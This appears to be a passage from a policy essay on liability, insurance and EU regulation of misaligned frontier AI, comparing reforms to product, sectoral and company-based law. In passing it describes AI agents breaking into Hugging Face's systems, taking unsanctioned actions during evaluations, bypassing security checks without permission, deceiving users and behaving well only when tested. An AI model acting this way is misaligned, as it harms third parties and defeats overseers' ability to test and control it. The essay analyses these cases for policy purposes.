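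*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that smaller harms linked to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that a huge award may not show a developer what to change. An economic model by Chen and colleagues partly supports Weil. In the model, raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can discourage companies from giving AI products too much autonomy. But liability cannot produce the ideal amount of research into reducing extreme risks, and regulation that limits those risks may do better.

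### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil would also make developers pay even when they had taken reasonable care. This is called strict liability, and American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill in July that would apply strict liability to frontier developers. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms.

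Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the RAND study, prefers negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. He expects dangerous capabilities to become so widespread that courts will struggle to call them uncommon. He also argues that strict liability gives a developer less reason to be careful when an accident would bankrupt it anyway, whereas under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury to spare the company.

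In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a possible disaster costing $200 billion. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
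| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule would lead the developer to choose that programme, because it would then pay $50 million for safety and nothing in damages. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would again choose the basic one, since risking bankruptcy would cost it less than complying. In this example, a negligence rule can therefore improve the developer's choice, but it does not lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme.

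Another advantage of negligence is that it does not require a product or a sale, so it can cover a model that escapes during testing. Its main weakness is that a victim must usually show what the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden by letting a jury infer negligence when a model does something, such as stealing, that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it.

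### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil's third proposal is to make developers buy liability insurance, and to require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough money instead. This would help when managers dismiss the risk, because an insurer or investors would have to agree with them. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) shows that he was still advocating all three proposals in February.

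The usual precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance, and the law limits their liability. If an accident exhausts one operator's policy, the others must contribute. The two layers provide roughly $16 billion, while the 2011 Fukushima accident has cost Japan about ten times as much. Weil objects to copying this system for AI. The Act leaves the public to cover the cost of the worst accidents, which may be acceptable when engineers know how to run a plant safely. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear that risk themselves.

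Private insurance has a similar limit. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. An insurer covering the first €10 billion of the trillion-euro harm would need to charge only about €10 million a year for that risk, or 1% of the expected harm. That premium alone would hardly change the developer's behaviour, so compulsory insurance would have to rely on the conditions insurers set, such as inspections, limits on an agent's access or outside testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such conditions could still reduce existential risks, which no company can insure, because precautions against lesser catastrophes often help prevent existential ones too.

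Two other proposals would increase the money available to pay damages. In one, described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), frontier companies would share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. Five companies worth €100 billion each could pay up to €500 billion, which would raise their combined expected payment to €500 million a year. The company taking the risk would still expect to lose only €100 million a year, but its rivals would have a strong reason to demand better safety and to share their own methods. That might slow a race between the companies, although competition authorities would need to watch what else they agreed on.

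*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure AI risks that private companies cannot, and charge each developer according to its risk. A correct premium for the trillion-euro harm would be €1 billion a year. The developer would pay it before any accident, so its limited assets would matter much less. But officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Weil doubted a tax on AI risk because it requires the same estimate.

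### What insurers are doing

So far, many insurers have tried to avoid AI risk. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. In July, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, wrote that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI more widely. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked their cover.

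Many other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Exclusions may cause disputes too. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that businesses now use AI for tasks as ordinary as drafting advertisements and screening job applicants, so an insurer could try to apply a broadly worded exclusion to many losses. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

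Some insurers see a market in covering AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now expressly include AI in their main commercial policies, while American insurers still focus on excluding it. Since 2025 businesses have also been able to buy, through Lloyd's of London, specialist policies for losses from ordinary malfunctions of AI tools. In October 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of insurance for AI risks, which is 0.03% of a trillion-dollar harm.

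Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and frontier AI has produced few. Court cases may not help much, because most are dismissed or settled before anyone establishes the facts, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. The paper also notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. If legislators required AI insurance before insurers were willing to sell it, they would effectively ban new frontier models. Weil might accept that for a dangerous model, but an insurer that cannot measure the risk would refuse to cover safe models too.

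### Records that developers may not want to keep

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that outsiders know too little about developers' safety measures, tests and management to check their claims or decide who is liable after an accident. They propose that developers document these things systematically, and that courts use voluntary safety standards as evidence of reasonable care. Good records would also help courts avoid judging in hindsight, by showing what the developer knew when it released the model.

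They also suggest capping liability for developers that obtain a safety certification. A cap gives developers a reason to seek certification but weakens the threat of damages. If certification limited the €100 billion developer's liability to €10 billion, its expected payment for the trillion-euro harm would fall from €100 million a year to €10 million. Protection would then depend almost entirely on the certifier, which would need a way to test models that may detect that they are being tested.

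Record-keeping also conflicts with a developer's interest in avoiding lawsuits. A test showing that a model evades oversight can help engineers fix it, but can also help a victim prove that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this gives developers a reason not to investigate, and finds it especially worrying because society relies on them to discover the risks of frontier AI. Strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence that a model can cause harm would still help victims.

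He suggests that a developer that lost a case should pay extra if it had failed to look for the harm, disclose it or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. This would put managers' own money at risk, though their fortunes are also tiny compared with a trillion euros. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he wrote a newspaper article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He now argues that, because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge, the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs, and must empower independent experts to check that they do.

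## Should the gaps be closed by changing general law or AI law?

Lawmakers who want to impose such duties on developers have to decide which law should contain them. Existing law has five main failures in dealing with misalignment:

- Most duties do not apply to a model before its release.
- General product law does not expressly require anyone to assess misalignment.
- No technical test reliably shows whether a model is misaligned.
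- Few authorities have the staff to investigate a frontier model.
- A company harmed by someone else's AI agent cannot claim under EU product liability law.

### Let each sector's law take the lead

Some industries think separate AI rules mostly repeat what the law already requires. MedTech Europe, a trade association for medical device makers, argues that EU device law already has strict safety and performance requirements. In its view, the AI Act adds paperwork without raising the standard and may delay patients' access to new devices. Sector regulators also know their own products, so a medical device specialist is more likely than an AI specialist to understand what happens when an insulin pump miscalculates a dose.

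The European Parliament largely took this side in the 2026 negotiations over the Digital Omnibus. Its members argued that the AI Act's obligations could be less strict for products under sectoral laws, such as toys and radio equipment, according to Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. MedTech Europe describes Parliament's position as full integration of the AI requirements into sectoral law. The Commission wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly.

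The dispute concerned an annex to the AI Act that lists other product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements come mainly from the sectoral law. Talks collapsed on 28 April over which laws belonged in which section, according to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached*. Germany's main demand was to move machinery to Section B, Agence Europe reports, and the early May deal moved it there.

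Parliament won much less for other products. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* explains that the Commission can limit the AI Act's application to toys, lifts, boats and medical devices, but only where the sectoral law has similar requirements for AI. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that ending double assessment will save a typical small machinery maker up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is a lobby group's upper estimate, but the duplication does exist.

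A coding agent belongs to no sector, so removing duplication would not fix any of the five failures for it. Sectoral law can help when a frontier model controls a regulated product. For example, machinery rules can require a warehouse robot to have an emergency stop, and a specialised authority can test that stop. But the robot's manufacturer may have licensed the model from its developer, and no machinery inspector will examine what the developer does with the model before release.

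The US venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reply that training may give a model a tendency to deceive, and that users, who may themselves be the ones deceived, can seldom detect this or do much about it.

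Rules on use are not necessarily lighter either. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

### Rewrite general product law

The Commission is already revising the laws on product conformity, market surveillance and technical standards in a package called the European Product Act. Ashton's *European product act* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, shows that the package focuses mainly on faster standards, digital records for products and unsafe goods ordered online, rather than on AI agents. About 5.8 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2025, roughly four times as many as in 2022.

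Even so, some of the ideas would help with AI. One is an EU market surveillance authority, which France and two large industry associations support. It could afford a team of specialists in frontier agents, but the 27 national authorities probably could not each afford one. By September, the Commission had drafted an import law with centralised enforcement and a market surveillance fee, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). The fee could help pay for the team, though the draft is aimed at illegal goods, especially from China.

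Ashton also notes that the present framework focuses on when a product first reaches the market. The Commission has considered reassessing products later, for example after repair or recycling. The same approach would suit an AI agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

The industry association Orgalim wants to extend the legal definition of a product that presents a risk to cover products whose non-compliance causes economic harm, in order to protect companies from unfair competition. If legislators worded the change broadly, an authority could also act against an AI agent that emptied its user's savings account, provided the agent had breached a requirement.

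None of these changes would make a manufacturer assess misalignment. To require that, legislators would need to amend the Cyber Resilience Act or a similar law. They could write the broad reading of "vulnerability" into the definition, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* recommends adding an explicit provision instead of stretching a technical term that is too narrow for a law's purpose. The paper is about the word "model", but the advice applies equally well to "vulnerability".

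An amendment for AI agents could therefore contain four separate provisions:

- Manufacturers would have to assess and limit harmful actions that an agent takes without its user's permission, whether or not an attacker is involved.
- Agents with broad access to computers would join the list of "important" products, which face stricter checks.
- Manufacturers would have to report serious damage that their agent does to other people's systems.
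- The main duties would also apply when a manufacturer uses an agent itself.

The first provision would create the missing duty to assess misalignment, at least for agents within the Act's scope. The second might not need new legislation, because the Commission can already add categories to the list. One criterion is whether a product's function could disrupt or damage many other products, and a powerful coding agent fits that quite well. The third would cover the agent from Lyon that attacks only Hugging Face. The fourth would cover some internal deployment and is the most ambitious, but it has precedents in other EU product laws.

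The main difficulty is time. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main duties start in December 2027. If an amendment proposed in January 2027 took as long, it would apply in April 2032. Legislators can work faster, and the Digital Omnibus took about eight months, but it mostly postponed and simplified duties instead of creating new ones.

The Act also covers products ranging from doorbells to operating systems. Rules on loss of control are irrelevant to a doorbell maker, so legislators would have to define AI agents and write a separate chapter for them, which would amount to AI law inside a general law. That might still be worthwhile, because the Act already has reporting channels, fines and a recall procedure.

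### What would a behavioural standard measure?

General law could also rely on technical standards for testing how an agent behaves as well as how secure it is. The draft risk-management standard for the AI Act is a small start. Nannini and colleagues report that it would require providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying its risks. Measuring whether an agent can be trusted with autonomy is much harder.

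Suppose a standard required a laboratory to give a coding agent tasks in which a security check blocks the obvious solution, and to count how often the agent got around the check without permission. If this never happened in 30,000 independent trials, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 10,000 (the usual rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials). If users' agents met 50 million such checks a year, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 5,000 unauthorised actions.

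The method becomes impractical for very rare events, because ruling out a rate above one in a billion with the same confidence would take three billion trials. No number of trials is enough if the agent recognises that it is in a laboratory. A behavioural standard could therefore supply the missing technical test for frequent, visible misbehaviour, but not for a model that behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to do great harm.

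Industry and consumer groups disagree about who should write such standards. Ashton reports that Orgalim wants binding deadlines of nine to 12 months. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, would replace the current system with a permanent, independent group of experts inside the Commission. According to the law firm MAAK, the Commission has already proposed new rules on standardisation.

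In June 2026, EU negotiators also agreed that, under several product laws, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies do not produce standards. This power lasts only 48 months. It would help if the standards bodies were slow, but not if researchers still did not know how to test for misalignment.

### Was product safety the right model for the AI Act?

Some scholars think basing the AI Act on product law was a mistake. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the Act combines two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and could fail if regulators ignore their differences. Certifying that a recruitment tool respects human dignity is much harder than testing whether a toy's paint is toxic. Oxford Law Blogs makes a similar point about enforcement, which relies on standards and market surveillance instead of an authority that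 can forbid a company to use a system.

This criticism is weaker when applied to misalignment, which threatens people's safety and property as well as their rights. Two other objections matter more. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that detailed process rules improve safety only if the regulator has correctly predicted which processes will prevent the harm. Nobody can yet predict this for frontier agents with much confidence. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions between people, organisations and machines. On this view, product certification is too narrow, and the EU's code of practice should cover more than product standards do.

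The best argument for changing general product law is that its tools have a long record. Authorities know how to order a recall, manufacturers know how to follow a standard, and duties to monitor products after sale have exposed dangers that nobody found beforehand. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes methods for managing risks to health and safety as more mature than those for fundamental rights. A new regime for AI would have to build this experience from nothing.

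But the record is mixed even for ordinary goods. Ashton describes a 2025 check of toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces, in which 84% of the products tested in laboratories were dangerous. The authorities chose goods that were likely to break the rules, so the products were not a representative sample of what Europeans buy. Still, authorities checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024.

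Recalls and post-sale monitoring carry over to AI better than pre-sale certificates do. An authority can order a developer to restrict a misbehaving agent without knowing why it misbehaves, as car regulators have done with driverless taxis, but a certificate gives little assurance if no test can support it.

### Give frontier AI its own regime

Supporters of a separate regime want duties that start while a developer is training a model or using it internally. Staff of the non-profits The Future Society and SaferAI have contributed to research that supports this position. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were legally binding, and that outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions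 required a model's developer to evaluate it.

Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities mostly have to wait for harm before they can act. This is good evidence that countries relying on older law have not filled the gap, although it doesn't prove they couldn't.

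Testing has itself become dangerous. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. A law that applies only once a product is sold would not cover these runs.

The simplest reform for the EU would be to start Article 55's duties when a developer begins training a model above the threshold or first lets staff use it, whether or not the developer plans to sell it. Legislators could also narrow the testing exclusion so that it no longer covers harm to outsiders. Together, these changes would close the gap in coverage before release and end most of the argument about whether the AI Act applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

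The regime would also need someone to check what developers report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with secure access to non-public information assess developers' systems and practices and verify their safety claims. This would partly make up for the shortage of experts in government. Auditors would still lack a test for misalignment, but they could see when a developer's own results were inconsistent.

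American campaigners want the law to set a minimum standard as well. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That describes the American laws fairly, but Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. ARI also says the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. In a later proposal, ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. A statute would make such decisions more predictable and give companies grounds to challenge them.

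The most serious practical objection is that a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that the developer knows the model best, but points out that the developer lacks the full context in which each customer uses it. For example, the developer of the model in the travel company's booking assistant might never learn which tools the company had added. A regime for frontier models would therefore also need a duty for firms that build agents. A sensible basis for that duty is Nannini and colleagues' suggestion that a provider begin by listing everything its agent can do, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

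The location of developers is another problem. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people use AI, because they have little power over American companies and the AI Act's enforcement is politically fragile. The EU could partly avoid this problem by requiring developers to hand over records of a model's internal use before selling it in Europe. But that would not help with a research model that its developer never intends to sell, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

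Open models make enforcement even harder. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) observes that the best downloadable models may now trail the best proprietary ones by quarters instead of years. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, replies that a rich laboratory could afford the tests more easily than a small open-source team. Public funding could reduce that unfairness, but no test could retrieve weights people had already downloaded.

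### Regulate the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers as companies. Their illustrative wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties would apply to all its frontier AI work, including training, security and internal deployment.

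A pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so it makes sense for regulators to approve the pill itself. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank. A hosted AI model is more like a bank's product than a pill, because its developer can change its safeguards, tools or weights at any time.

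The proposal also avoids several disputes about thresholds. Training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities when progress came mostly from larger training runs. According to Caputo (2025), regulators could then track the necessary hardware and roughly predict the next model's capabilities, but that period seemed to be ending. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, partly because it used more computing power on each answer. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A company's research budget is easier to measure and changes more slowly.

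A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for it, because a developer would become subject to regulation only if it discovered, for example, that its model was deceptive. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, regulation would cover the company whatever it found. They suggest the company could report new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide whether an update had created a new model.

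The July break-in shows the advantage of company-based rules, under which the disputes over the testing exclusion and GPT-5.6's role would not matter. A supervisor could ask why OpenAI resumed its tests after the earlier warnings, and could consider the agents as a group even if no single model crossed a threshold.

But the trigger does not determine what the company must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave this open, with options ranging from public disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. A law could cover every frontier developer and still require no assessment of misalignment. The proposal would close the gap in coverage before release, but closing the other gaps depends on which requirements legislators add.

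A company might try to avoid rules for the largest developers by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that there are too few frontier developers for this to go unnoticed. They admit they have no very good answer if many smaller companies could build dangerous models for far less than $1 billion, in which case rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but no longer enough.

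Andreessen Horowitz prefers to base the thresholds for regulation on revenue, which would protect start-ups. But a company could spend billions on a powerful model for its own use and have no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that company. They also consider a hybrid, in which training one very large model would make the whole company subject to the rules. California's SB 53, which has thresholds for both compute and revenue, already resembles this hybrid.

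Another open question is who would supervise these companies. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, similar to the body that oversees American stockbrokers, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal to a government agency and then to the courts. Such a body could pay well enough to hire experts, but the industry might come to control it. The supervising agency would need enough expertise of its own to notice, which would partly defeat the purpose of leaving supervision to a separate body.

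### What each reform would repair

| Failure | Sectoral law first | Amended general law | Separate frontier regime | Company-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage before release | Not repaired | Repaired only if the law also covers a manufacturer's own use | Repaired if duties start with training or internal use | Repaired for companies above the threshold |
| No duty to assess misalignment | Repaired only for some regulated products | Repaired for agents in scope, if legislators add an explicit duty | Repaired for frontier models, but not for every agent built on them | Repaired only if legislators add the duty |
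| No technical test | Partly repaired for narrow tasks | Partly repaired by standards for frequent misbehaviour | Not repaired, though auditors would see more evidence | Not repaired, for the same reason |
| No capable authority | Repaired in some sectors | Partly repaired by an EU authority with AI specialists | Repaired if the AI Office or its equivalent has enough staff | Easier to repair, because there are few companies to supervise |
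| No compensation for harmed companies | Not repaired | Repaired only by changing liability law | Not repaired | Not repaired |

These reforms are compatible. The EU could start Article 55's duties earlier, extend them to a developer's whole business and still use the Cyber Resilience Act to limit what an installed agent can access. If legislators could make only one change soon, starting Article 55's duties earlier would probably achieve the most, because the duties, the code of practice and the AI Office already exist.

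Compensation needs a separate reform. The most direct one would be to let companies claim under the Product Liability Directive and to extend it to data that people use for work. Businesses can often protect themselves through contracts, but a company cannot negotiate one with everyone whose AI agent might break into its servers. Compulsory insurance alone would not solve this problem, because a liability insurer pays only when the victim has a valid claim.
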